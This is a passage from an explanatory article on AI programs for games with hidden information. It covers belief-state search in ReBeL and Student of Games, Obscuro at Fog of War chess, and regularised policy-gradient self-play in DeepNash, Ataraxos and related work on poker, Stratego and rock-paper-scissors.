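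The larger definition makes both states and moves bigger. In the 52-card game, a public belief state contains the betting and 52 probabilities for each player, or 104 probabilities. A move needs a probability for each of three actions with each of 52 cards, which makes 156 numbers. In hold'em, which has 1,326 possible private hands, three actions would require 3,978 numbers. A player in the referee's game has infinitely many moves to choose from, compared with about 30 in chess.

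Brown and colleagues point out that a poker program can keep the new positions smaller by leaving out the full order of the betting. It does need each player's contribution to the pot, the shared cards and whether anyone has bet in the current round. The rest of the hand's history matters only through its effect on the probabilities.

### Nobody announces a strategy

The conversion assumes that the players' strategies are common knowledge: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Facebook AI (2020), where Brown and colleagues did this work, acknowledges that human opponents don't announce their strategies. Brown and colleagues mention in a footnote the defence that an opponent who plays repeatedly would eventually work out a player's strategy. That defence relies on session history, which the referee's game leaves out.

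The conversion differs here from the argument that a player's observation is the whole record of play. Bayes' rule needs the announced probabilities in the table's third column, and a real opponent keeps those secret. A second player who sees a bet in Kuhn's game can't tell which of the three positions the game has reached, except from earlier hands or from an assumption about the opponent. One could enlarge the state again to include a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using, as the Bayesian players of Southey and colleagues did. But the state would then be a summary of the session, and the two views would agree. Programs built on public belief states instead aim for an equilibrium strategy, which is safe whatever the opponent's strategy is.

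Even then, a solution to the referee's game may not be safe in the original game. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of announcing strategies to work on cooperative games by Nayyar and colleagues in 2013. Suppose two partners win if they show the same side of a coin, and the second can't see what the first has chosen. If the first announces heads, the second shows heads and they win. Announcing is harmless here because the partners want the same thing.

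In Kuhn's game, once the first player has announced the strategy in the table, a second player with a queen loses one chip on average by folding or by calling, so folding every queen is part of an equilibrium in the referee's game. If the first player tried to bluff more, the second player would hear the announcement and start calling. Without a referee, opponents don't announce their strategies. If the second player folds every queen, the first player can then bet every jack as well as every king, turning the usual loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand into a profit of 1/18. Sokota and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the referee's game can correspond to strategies in the original game that are as exploitable as possible. The conversion gives correct values for positions, but a player can't always use the strategies that come with them.

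They also found a cure, which is to give both players a small reward for randomising. Every position then has exactly one equilibrium, and this equilibrium carries over to the original game. It is not quite an equilibrium of the game without the reward, but its exploitability is at most

α × T × log m,

where α is the size of the reward, T is the number of moves in the game and m is the largest number of actions at any decision. A smaller reward therefore brings the strategy as close to equilibrium as anyone likes. Sokota and colleagues tested this only on Kuhn's game and the rock-paper-scissors game with double stakes for scissors. The two large programs that use public belief states came earlier and avoid the problem in other ways.

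### ReBeL

The first is ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning), which Brown and colleagues built at Facebook AI. They modeled it on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by combining self-play with lookahead. ReBeL also learns through self-play.

1. Starting from the current public belief state, the program sets up the next few actions as a small game.
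2. It runs CFR on this small game. In every iteration it works out what beliefs the current strategies would produce at each point where the small game stops, and a neural network estimates what each private hand is worth there.
3. It averages the resulting values for each hand at the starting point and adds them to the network's training data.
4. It picks one iteration at random, follows that iteration's strategies to a stopping point, and begins again from the beliefs there. This continues until the hand is over.

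One player sometimes acts at random so that training also covers unusual situations. The network gives a value for each private hand, rather than one for the whole position, because each move consists of 156 numbers and there are too many possible moves to search one by one. These values show how the position's value would change if a particular hand became more likely, and CFR uses them to improve the strategy a little in each iteration.

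DeepStack's network learned from randomly generated situations, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go from stones placed at random on the board. They compared training on random beliefs with training through self-play, using a version of hold'em in which the players automatically check or call for the first two betting rounds. The network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful. With the self-play network, ReBeL was about as exploitable as a strategy produced by 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game.

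During a match ReBeL has no access to the opponent's strategy, so it can't compute the true public belief state. It runs the same procedure as in training, picks a random iteration, and acts as if both players had been following that iteration's strategies. The resulting strategy may be unbalanced in any one hand, but Brown and colleagues proved that ReBeL's play is close to equilibrium on average, provided the network is accurate and the opponent can't predict the random choice. Sokota and colleagues point out that with this method ReBeL has to use the same number of iterations in a match as in training, and can't revise its plan until play has left the part of the game it searched.

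ReBeL played 7,500 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals who faced Libratus, and won by 16.5 bb/100, with a standard error of 6.9. It also beat two earlier programs, Slumbot by 4.5 bb/100 and Baby Tartanian8 by 0.9 bb/100. Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by 6.3 bb/100, so these results don't show that ReBeL is the stronger player. Its advantage is that it needed much less knowledge of poker, although its designers still limited it to nine actions at each decision in training.

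Brown and colleagues also tested ReBeL on small versions of Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, where they could measure exploitability. In three of these, ReBeL's exploitability was at most 0.015 to 0.024, while CFR on the whole game reached 0.001 to 0.002. In a game without hidden information, every belief is a certainty and ReBeL becomes much like AlphaZero, but they did not test it on chess or Go.

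### Student of Games

A team at DeepMind ran that test. *Player of Games* (Schmid, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) introduced a program for chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2023), a journal paper, described the final version under its new name.

Like ReBeL, Student of Games has a network that takes a public belief state and estimates the value of each private hand. The network also suggests how to play each hand. The search starts with a very small tree of possible continuations. It repeatedly updates the strategies throughout the tree with CFR, then adds new positions where the current strategies and the network's suggestions lead. In self-play, the program saves some of the positions it gave the network and later searches them separately. It trains the network on the results of those searches and of the games. Like DeepStack,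 the program uses opt-out payoffs to keep its strategies consistent from one move to the next. It can therefore search for longer in a match than it did in training, which ReBeL cannot do.

Schmid and colleagues measured the program's strength at chess and Go in Elo ratings, on which a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent. The table uses a separate scale for each game, with the weakest program at zero. Stockfish is a leading chess program, tested here in an old version. A simulation is one step of adding to the search tree.

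| Game | Program | Relative Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | AlphaZero, 60,000 simulations | 592 |
| Chess | Stockfish 8, 16 threads, 4 seconds | 530 |
| Chess | Student of Games, 60,000 simulations | 420 |
| Chess | Stockfish 8, 1 thread, 0.1 seconds | 0 |
| Go | AlphaZero, 16,000 simulations | 3,139 |
| Go | Student of Games, 16,000 simulations | 1,970 |
| Go | Pachi, 100,000 simulations | 869 |
| Go | GNU Go | 0 |

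The 172-point gap in chess means that Student of Games would score about 27% against AlphaZero. In Go the gap is 1,169 points, and it would win about one game in 800. In actual play, it won two of 400 games against a version of AlphaZero that searched half as much. The two programs trained on similar amounts of hardware. Schmid and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's search is more efficient when nothing is hidden, and they attribute the difference to the generality of Student of Games. AlphaZero follows one promising line at a time, while CFR revisits the whole tree in every iteration, so doubling the number of iterations takes about four times as long.

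Generality seems to have weakened play in poker too. Student of Games beat Slumbot by 0.7 bb/100 over 3.1 million hands. In separate tests, ReBeL had beaten Slumbot by 4.5 bb/100, and Supremus, a specialised poker program based on DeepStack, had beaten it by 17.6.

In Scotland Yard, detectives chase a fugitive called Mr. X around a map of London for 24 rounds. They always see whether he takes a taxi, a bus or the underground, but they see his location only on certain rounds. The public belief state in this game can be pictured as a map with a probability at each place where he might be. The detectives have nothing to hide, so only one side's beliefs matter. Student of Games used 400 simulations per search and won 55% of its games against PimBot, the best earlier program, which used 10 million. PimBot picks a possible location for Mr. X and then searches as if he were there. PimBot played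 no better with 10 million simulations than with one million.

One algorithm can therefore play both kinds of game well, which is the strongest evidence for this view. But it doesn't search them in exactly the same way. When the search reaches a new position in chess or Go, it adds only the most promising move, because one good move is enough. In poker and Scotland Yard, it adds every move, because the best strategy may require mixing several.

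### When players share little knowledge

Both programs must list every private hand each player could hold. This is practical in hold'em, which has 1,326 possible hands. But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information* that the computation required grows with the amount of hidden information, and the board game Stratego has more than 10^33 secret starting arrangements.

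A public belief state can also be very large even when each player is unsure about very little. Zhang and Sandholm (2021) give an example in *Subgame solving without common knowledge* that begins with a random whole number from 1 to 100. One player is told half the number, rounded down. The other is told the result of adding one to the number, halving it and rounding down. If the number is 50, both players are told 25. The first player then knows that the number is 50 or 51, and the second knows that it is 49 or 50. But the first player has to allow for 51, in which case the second player would be considering 51 and 52. If it were 52, the first player would be considering 52 and 53, and so on up to 100. The same chain runs down to 1. Each player has narrowed the number down to two possibilities, but common knowledge rules out none of the hundred, so a public belief state has to cover them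 all.

Hold'em avoids such chains because both players see every bet and every shared card. Their common knowledge leaves only the private cards uncertain, and in the two-player game these can be dealt in at most about 1.6 million ways. Brown and colleagues say ReBeL would fail in reconnaissance chess, where players see only the parts of the board they choose to inspect, because the players lack common knowledge.

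### Chess with part of the board hidden

Fog of War chess, another such game, comes close to a controlled experiment on the difference between chess and poker. It has the same pieces, starting position and moves as chess, and no cards or dice, but players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to. Since players may not know that their king is under attack, there is no check or checkmate, and the game ends when somebody captures a king.

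Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, analyse the endgame with only the two kings left, which is an immediate draw in ordinary chess. In one example, Black's king is in the corner on a8, White's is on c6, and White is to move. Both players know this. White can move to b6 or c7, and Black can't see which. Black must then move, and the only sensible squares are a7 and b8.

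| | Black goes to a7 | Black goes to b8 |
|---|---|---|
| White went to b6 | White captures the king | The game continues |
| White went to c7 | The game continues | White captures the king |

Hiding each player's king from the opponent has turned a drawn chess position into a guessing game like rock-paper-scissors. White should choose at random, which wins immediately half the time and leaves White with an advantage the other half.

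In one game, a program playing White also bluffed by capturing with an unprotected bishop on a square that Black was defending. Black couldn't see whether White's queen was guarding the bishop, so taking it would have risked Black's own queen. Hiding part of a chessboard is therefore enough to produce mixed strategies and bluffs within a single game, without cards or chance.

### Obscuro

Chains of "I think that you think" become very long in Fog of War chess. Zhang and Sandholm found two positions, each reached after two moves by both sides, that are linked by nine levels of such reasoning. A player often can't tell which of a million positions is on the board, and the set of positions that common knowledge fails to rule out can reach 10^18, which is too many for any program to list during a game.

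In 2021 Zhang and Sandholm proposed knowledge-limited subgame solving, which leaves out most of the possibilities. In the number game, the first player would consider 50 and 51, which might be correct, and 49 and 52, which the second player might think possible, and would ignore the other 96.

The method can make a strategy easier to exploit. Suppose a program is given a number from 1 to 100 that has no effect on the game. It then shows heads or tails, and the opponent wins by showing the same side. The program's existing strategy shows heads 52% of the time, whatever the number. When the number is 37, the program recalculates only its play for 37 and assumes that it will still show heads 52% of the time for the other numbers. It therefore shows tails, to bring the total closer to half. But the same calculation leads it to show tails for every number, so an opponent who always shows tails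 wins every time. In experiments on ten small games, the method increased exploitability in only one, which the researchers had designed as a difficult case. In Kuhn's game, it reduced the exploitability of a deliberately weak strategy from 0.0124 to 0.0015.

The program they built on this method in 2021 was the first to play Fog of War chess well, but it lost 9–1 to the top-rated human. Its successor, Obscuro, released in 2025, keeps a list of all the positions consistent with its observations, about 17,000 on average. Before each move it takes a random sample of a few hundred and combines them with what is still relevant from its previous search. It then alternates between running a fast form of CFR and adding new positions until time runs out. The 2021 program left its strategy unchanged for positions that it could rule out but its opponent might not. Obscuro's main change is to improve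 its strategy for those positions too, which helps it plan bluffs further ahead.

Obscuro scores the positions where its search stops with Stockfish's evaluation for ordinary chess, which assumes that both players can see the whole board. Giving each position a single score is unsound in theory when information is hidden. Zhang and Sandholm argued in 2021 that it does little harm in Fog of War chess, because the pieces each side has left matter most, and both players know which pieces those are. In this respect the game is closer to chess than to poker.

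Obscuro also randomises sparingly. It chooses among at most three moves, and only when its calculations indicate that its strategy is safe. Otherwise it plays the move with the highest probability. In a 1,000-game match it scored 70.2% against a version of itself without these limits. Mixing still matters, because the limits mainly stop temporary errors in the calculation from deciding a move. Over 10,000 games against itself, Obscuro opened with d4 as White 66.4% of the time and with c4 29.6%. As Black, it played each of four different first moves between 15% and 33% of the time.

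The table shows its main match results, with draws counting as half a point.

| Opponent | Games | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 program | 1,000 | 85.1% |
| Human players rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97% |
| The top-ranked human | 20 | 80% |

Obscuro won sixteen games and lost four against the top-ranked player, who was rated 2318. Two equal players would produce a result at least this lopsided about 1.2% of the time. The games were fast, as is usual in Fog of War chess, with three minutes for each player plus two seconds per move. Obscuro ran on an ordinary six-core desktop computer. It was the first program to surpass the best humans at the game, and it never computed a public belief state. Fog of War chess, like poker, can in principle be converted into a game like chess, but the converted game is far too large to use.

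Obscuro doesn't model its opponents either. The match took place over two days, so the human player could study the first ten games overnight, while Obscuro did not try to learn how he played. Its strategy involves risks that make sense against a perfect opponent. For example, White can begin with c4 and, if Black replies d5, move the queen to a4. The queen then attacks the black king, but Black can't see it. Obscuro occasionally fails to block this attack, because guarding against it every time would weaken its play too much elsewhere, so even a beginner could beat it in three moves. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that a program might do better to avoid such risks if it knew its opponent was weak.

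## The view that ordinary reinforcement learning is enough

Obscuro, ReBeL and the champion poker programs all use methods designed for hidden information. AlphaZero did not need such methods for chess. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and becomes more likely to choose actions that turned out well. A more recent view is that much the same kind of learning can also handle poker-like games if its designers change a few settings.

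For about a decade, most researchers believed that ordinary reinforcement learning was not enough for games with hidden information. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes how the supposed failure of plain self-play led researchers to build dozens of specialised learning algorithms on game-theoretic methods such as CFR. Samuel Sokota, one of the team, says in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) that people had "pretty much taken for granted" that the specialised algorithms were the right ones. Rock-paper-scissors shows why they had good reason to think so.

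### Learners that go round in circles

Researchers call a strategy a policy. Policy gradient methods, the family at issue here, change a policy in small steps, each shifting some probability towards the actions that have been producing higher rewards.

Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself, and both start by throwing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this policy, paper earns 1/4 of a unit per round on average, scissors loses 1/4 and rock breaks even. In a simple version of the method, the program multiplies the probability of each throw by 4^q, where q is that throw's average payoff, and then rescales the results to sum to one. This multiplies paper's probability by about 1.41 and scissors' by about 0.71, and rescaling gives 49% rock, 34% paper and 17% scissors. The copy makes the same change, so the next update uses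 payoffs against the new policy.

| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 49% | 34% | 17% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 20% | 65% | 15% | 0.44 |
| 7 | 8% | 7% | 84% | 0.77 |
| 11 | 93% | 2% | 6% | 0.87 |

The program moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and each swing is wider than the last. After eleven updates, it is much easier to beat than when it began.

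More training doesn't help, because every update takes the policy further from equilibrium. The three values of q always add up to zero, so the three multipliers have a product of one, and the product of the probabilities, r × p × s, changes only when the program rescales them. Rescaling divides each probability by a number that is never less than one, because a policy breaks even against itself on average and 4^q curves upwards. The product therefore keeps falling, and it is largest at equilibrium, where all three probabilities are one third. Smaller steps only slow the spiral.

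CFR avoids the problem by averaging all its past strategies. That is easy with a table of probabilities but awkward with a neural network, because averaging the weights of two very different networks doesn't average their strategies. Designers would have to store the old networks or train another one to imitate their average strategy, so they would much rather use the latest policy.

### The magnet

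The remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy, which researchers call the magnet. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, named their version magnetic mirror descent. Write x_t for the current policy, m for the magnet and q_t(a) for what action a earns at present. The next policy is the x that maximises

sum over a of x(a) q_t(a) − α D(x, m) − (1/η) D(x, x_t),

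where D(x, y) is the sum over a of x(a) log(x(a)/y(a)). This quantity is zero when two policies are the same and grows as they differ more. The first term rewards winning, the second keeps the policy near the magnet, and the third limits the size of each step. If the magnet chooses evenly among all actions, the second term amounts to a reward for randomising, like the one that makes solutions of the referee's game safe.

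The solution is

x_{t+1}(a) ∝ [x_t(a) × m(a)^{αη} × e^{η q_t(a)}]^{1/(1+αη)}.

With α = 0 and η = log 4, or about 1.39, this is the update in the table above. If the magnet is the even mixture and α is 0.72, so that αη = 1, the only change is that the program takes a square root before rescaling. Square roots bring unequal numbers closer together (a ratio of four to one becomes two to one), which is enough to reverse the spiral.

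| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 41% | 35% | 24% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 32% | 38% | 31% | 0.06 |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 34% | 0.01 |
| 11 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.002 |

Sokota and colleagues proved that in games with a single decision, the policy approaches its resting point exponentially fast, but their proof requires smaller steps than these.

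This example makes the method look better than it is, because the magnet happens to be the equilibrium. If wins involving scissors count double, the equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. With the same magnet and penalty, the method settles at 43.7% rock, 31.7% paper and 24.6% scissors, which loses an average of 0.17 units per round to an opponent who always throws rock. *NashDreamer* (2026) makes the general point that with a fixed magnet the method stops at a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better actions but still sometimes choose worse ones.

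There are two ways to get closer. One is to weaken the penalty. At a tenth of its former strength the resting point is 41.0%, 39.0% and 20.1%, which loses only 0.01. The steps have to shrink along with the penalty, or the circling starts again. The other is to move the magnet to the resting point and repeat the process. In the same game, with the penalty at full strength, the next three resting points are:

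- 45.5%, 35.6% and 18.9%, which can lose 0.08 per round,
- 42.7%, 39.8% and 17.5%, which can also lose 0.08,
- 40.0%, 41.7% and 18.4%, which can lose 0.03.

Sokota and colleagues tried both on Kuhn's game, Leduc hold'em and two other small games. In each game, the latest policy kept approaching equilibrium about as fast as CFR's average does, though CFR+ was faster. According to *NashDreamer*, nobody has proved that magnetic mirror descent converges when the magnet moves or the penalty weakens. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that self-play with policy gradient methods can approach a regularised equilibrium in games with several decisions. A regularised equilibrium is an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. The guarantee covers the best policy found during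 training, which may not be the last.

### DeepNash

DeepMind had already used a moving magnet on Stratego, a very large game in which each player secretly arranges forty pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece meets an enemy piece. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which learned the game using Regularized Nash Dynamics.

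This method builds the penalty into the rewards. Whenever a player takes action a, it subtracts α log(x(a)/m(a)) from that player's reward and adds the same amount to the opponent's, so the game remains zero-sum. With α = 0.2 and a magnet that plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, a player who throws rock half the time loses 0.08 for each rock, and one who throws paper a quarter of the time gains 0.06 for each paper. The program trains until its policy settles, makes that policy the new magnet, and starts again. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that DeepNash does this with one neural network, which has separate outputs for arranging the pieces, choosing a piece, moving it and estimating who will win. DeepNash doesn't search during play.

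In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon and reached third place in its ranking. The Stratego paper by Sokota and colleagues later gave reasons to discount this result. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and those who remained didn't know that they were playing a program or that its strategy never changed. At the 2023 world championship DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

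### Testing the ordinary methods again

DeepNash and magnetic mirror descent were still somewhat specialised. But the three terms in the formula for magnetic mirror descent closely resemble parts of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method used for robots and video games. PPO also raises expected reward, limits the size of each update, and usually includes a bonus for randomising. Yet when Sokota and colleagues ran PPO with default settings in 2022, further training did not reliably make it harder to exploit.

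Rudolph and colleagues suspected the settings. To find out, they wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games with 6 to 27 million information sets each. Four are versions of tic-tac-toe and of Hex, a game of connecting two sides of a board, both on three-by-three boards where players can't see each other's moves. The fifth is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. They compared seven algorithms:

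- three generic policy gradient methods, namely PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent,
- Regularized Nash Dynamics,
- three specialised methods, called NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER, the last of which builds on CFR.

The experiments tested 50 combinations of settings for each pairing of game and algorithm, three times each, which took 5,250 training runs. Running the best five combinations for each pairing ten more times added another 1,750. Each run lasted ten million steps.

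The generic methods had the lowest exploitability and the best results in direct matches, and they performed about equally. NFSP and Regularized Nash Dynamics matched them in a few cases, PSRO did well only occasionally, and only in one game, and ESCHER was never competitive. The table gives some exploitability figures, where 1 means losing every game to the best response. The figures for magnetic mirror descent are approximate.

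| Game | PSRO, level that the best tenth of settings reached | Magnetic mirror descent | Table-based CFR variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tic-tac-toe | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.0004 |
| Hidden Hex, where bumping into a piece costs a turn | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.001 |

Generic learning beat other methods that train neural networks, but the last column shows that a form of CFR that stores every information set in a table came far closer to equilibrium. Such a table is practical for these small games, but Stratego is too large for one.

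The size of the randomising bonus mattered a great deal. The best values lay between 0.05 and 0.2, but seven popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01. Those defaults come from problems with a single learner, where a good policy seldom needs to be unpredictable. Earlier researchers may therefore have rejected PPO after testing it with settings that were very unlikely to work. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, saw the same effect in a four-player card game. Without a bonus, PPO often gave a single action a probability above 90%, even on the first play. It won 37.1% of games against three copies of a rule-based program, compared with 43.5% with a bonus of 0.05 and 39.7% with 0.1. Each figure comes from one training run.

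Rudolph and colleagues caution that their result may not generalise, because four of their five games resemble each other and they tested only one algorithm from each specialised family. They add that longer training or other settings might change how the algorithms rank.

### Ataraxos

Stronger evidence comes from Ataraxos, a Stratego program that Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2025. It learned only from self-play, using a regularised policy gradient method. Training starts with a strong regularisation penalty and large updates, and both are reduced as the program improves. When the researchers reduced the penalty too slowly, the program kept playing poorly. Reducing it too fast brought quick improvement, but the program then lost its randomness, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

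Training Ataraxos took about 160 million games and cost less than $8,000. DeepNash needed about 5.5 billion games, and its training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at the same year's prices.

Ataraxos also searches during play. Before each move, a second network generates likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. The program plays out its candidate moves from these arrangements, up to 40 moves ahead, to estimate each move's value. It then treats the values as another batch of training results, makes one more regularised update to its policy for this position, and picks a move at random using the updated policy's probabilities. A chess program would simply play the move with the highest value. In tests, this search raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When the researchers removed the term that keeps the new policy close to the old one, the rating fell to 1,733,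 far below its rating without search. The values are estimated against an opponent who plays like Ataraxos, so a policy that follows them too closely plays badly against other opponents.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent over 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, lost one and drew four. If the two were equally strong, Ataraxos would do at least this well in the 16 decisive games about once in 4,000 series. It then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. Ataraxos did not play DeepNash, because DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer runs.

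Ordinary reinforcement learning has succeeded in Generals.io as well as Stratego. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which players can't see most of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for it in seven days on four graphics cards, using plain policy gradient self-play and rewarding only wins and losses. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The version that played best used a running average of the network's weights during training, a technique distantly related to CFR's averaging.

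### Noise that a perfect critic cannot remove

Even a well-tuned learner has a difficulty with hidden information that it doesn't have in chess. After each game it must work out which actions deserve credit. The quantity it needs is an action's advantage, which is how much more that action earns on average than the policy's usual play from the same position. To estimate it, PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the result from each position. The critic may look at everyone's hidden information, because only training uses it. The standard method, generalized advantage estimation, follows the critic's prediction from the action to the end of the game and adds up the changes:

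advantage ≈ d₀ + λd₁ + λ²d₂ + …

Here d₀ is the change when the player acts, d₁ the change at the next action, and so on. The number λ, between 0 and 1, makes later changes count for less.

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) uses the game Matching Pennies to show what goes wrong. The first player chooses heads or tails, then the second player does the same. The first player wins one unit if the choices match and loses one if they don't.

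Suppose the second player can see the first player's choice. She always picks the other side, so the first player is certain to lose one unit. A perfect critic predicts −1 at the start, after the first choice and after the second. Its prediction never changes, so the estimated advantage of choosing heads is zero. This is correct because choosing tails also loses one unit.

If the first choice is hidden, the second player picks each side half the time at equilibrium, so a perfect critic predicts 0 at the start and still predicts 0 after the first player chooses heads. The second player's pick then makes the result +1 or −1. With λ = 1, the estimated advantage of heads is therefore +1 in half the games and −1 in the other half, while the correct figure is 0. Averaging reduces the error slowly, and after 100 games the typical error is still 0.1.

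The critic's predictions are correct in this example. The noise comes from the second player's random choice, and it persists throughout training because an equilibrium player has to keep choosing at random. In chess, a policy can settle on one move in each position, which removes this source of noise. Setting λ to zero would remove the noise in this example, but the estimate would then rely entirely on the critic's next prediction, and in practice critics' predictions contain errors.

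Fan and Farina's solution, Q-boosting, uses a critic that predicts a separate value for each action. Once the first player has chosen heads, the critic predicts +1 if the second player picks heads and −1 if she picks tails. The method compares the result with the prediction for the action she took, so the difference is zero either way, and the estimated advantage of heads is exactly 0. If the critic is imperfect, some of its error replaces the noise. Fan and Farina proved that the method still helps if the critic is accurate enough.

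Fan and Farina built the idea into a version of PPO called VRPO (Variance-Reduced Policy Optimization). On three of the games that Rudolph and colleagues used, its exploitability was more than 15% below that of every other policy gradient method they tuned, with about 5% more computation. They also trained it on heads-up no-limit hold'em for 63 hours on four graphics cards. Over a million hands against Slumbot, it won 3.3 bb/100, give or take 1.9. Fan and Farina don't count this as a decisive win, and Supremus won far more from Slumbot in separate tests. But VRPO does no search and has no preset list of bet sizes, and it processes the current hand only once before each action.

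### Training again before each move

Ataraxos makes a single extra update before it moves, while Kubicek and colleagues let the program make many in their work on test-time reinforcement learning. A network generates hidden situations that fit what the player has seen. The program plays games against itself from those situations, training a copy of its policy network as it goes, and then uses the copy to choose its move.

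This brings back the danger of unsafe subgame solving, in which a program assumes that the opponent followed the blueprint. Kubicek and colleagues tried two protections. One is a gadget, with a small temporary network deciding for the opponent whether to opt out. The other keeps the magnet fixed at the blueprint. They proved that if the program solves a whole one-decision game again in the second way, the exploitability of the new policy is at most

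ε + R√(4ε/α),

where ε is the blueprint's exploitability, R is the largest payoff and α is the strength of the penalty. For rock-paper-scissors with ε = 0.02 and α = 0.2, the formula allows an exploitability of up to 0.65, so the guarantee is weak unless the blueprint is excellent. In their experiments the policy stayed much closer to equilibrium than that. With a moving magnet it drifted towards the best response to the blueprint, which an opponent could easily beat.

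Their largest tests included Battleship, in which players hide ships on a grid and take turns firing at squares on the opponent's grid. With 10 or 30 seconds of extra training per decision, the program won more than 80% of games against blueprints from other training runs. The researchers gave those blueprints the same extra time to train from the start of the game, so the gain came from focusing the training on the current position. Ataraxos's one-step method brought only a small improvement in Battleship. In small games, extra training helped weak blueprints a great deal but sometimes made the strongest ones slightly worse.

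### What hidden information still changes

A chess program can start its practice games from any position, since the best move there doesn't depend on how the position arose. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, show that doing this can change the best strategy when information is hidden. They started some practice games from situations in recorded play because a learner making random moves in a long video game may never reach the interesting decisions.

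Starting practice hands partway through can teach a player the wrong strategy, as Kuhn's game shows. At equilibrium, one in four of the first player's bets is a bluff, and a second player with a queen does equally well by calling or folding. Suppose that many practice hands start just after a bet, with the first player holding a jack as often as a king. Calling with the queen then breaks even, while folding loses a chip, so the second player learns to call every time. In the real game, a first player who bets only kings would profit from this. Lanier and colleagues reduce the problem by telling the learner whether each hand began at the deal, and having it play using only what it learned for hands that did.

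So these methods use ordinary machinery, but their designers have to keep the policy random, lower the penalty at the right pace, and let search move the policy only a little. The methods have the same aim as CFR, a strategy that is safe against any opponent, and none of them uses session history. Ataraxos would play its hundredth game against Niemeijer just as it played its first. Kubicek and colleagues' program does learn during a game, but it returns to the blueprint afterwards. In early experiments without this reset, learning from one situation seemed to worsen the network's play in others, and the researchers leave lasting updates to future work.

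Niemeijer, by contrast, could learn from one game to the next. Sokota and colleagues had told him that Ataraxos would not adapt, and another former world champion, Vincent de Boer, considered this a large handicap for the program. Niemeijer also played two series of 50 games against it at Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. In the first, without search, Ataraxos won 26 games and lost 21. In the second, it used search but chose its starting arrangements the same way, so Niemeijer already had 50 games' experience of them. Ataraxos won 31 and lost 14.

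## How much a record of the opponent's play is worth

A record of past play can be worth a great deal against one opponent and very little against another. Billings used what he had learned of PsOpti's play to beat it easily, while Niemeijer could learn from each game against Ataraxos and still lost. Acting on the record is also risky, because a player who leaves equilibrium can be exploited. Researchers have measured both the gains and the potential losses, mostly in very small games.

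### A thousand throws against 43 programs

The record of play should matter more in repeated rock-paper-scissors than in poker, because players have nothing else to go on. Around 2000, Billings ran two contests for programs that play the game. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses the entries to build a benchmark of 43 programs, 25 from contestants and 18 simpler ones. One of the simple programs always throws rock, another throws scissors 60% of the time, and another takes its throws from the digits of pi. Most of the contestants' programs adapt to their opponents by looking for patterns in the record. A match lasts 1,000 throws, and a program's only information about its opponent is the earlier throws in that match.

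Lanctot and colleagues score each player on its average winnings per match against the 43 programs and on its average loss to whichever program does best against it. They use the second score as a stand-in for exploitability.

| Player | Average winnings | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, winner of the second contest | 288 | 3.65 |
| PopRL, a learner trained against the 43 programs | 258 | 10.98 |
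| Iocaine Powder, winner of the first contest | 255 | 5.00 |
| Chinchilla, a language model that predicts the next throw | 201 | 45.80 |
| Uniform random play | 0 | 9.31 |
| Regularized Nash Dynamics, DeepNash's method | −10 to 5 | 20 to 40 |

When one side plays at random, luck typically changes the result of a match by about 26 units, so Greenberg's 288 is far too large to be luck. The 9.31 for random play is only noise, because one of the 43 will always have been the luckiest.

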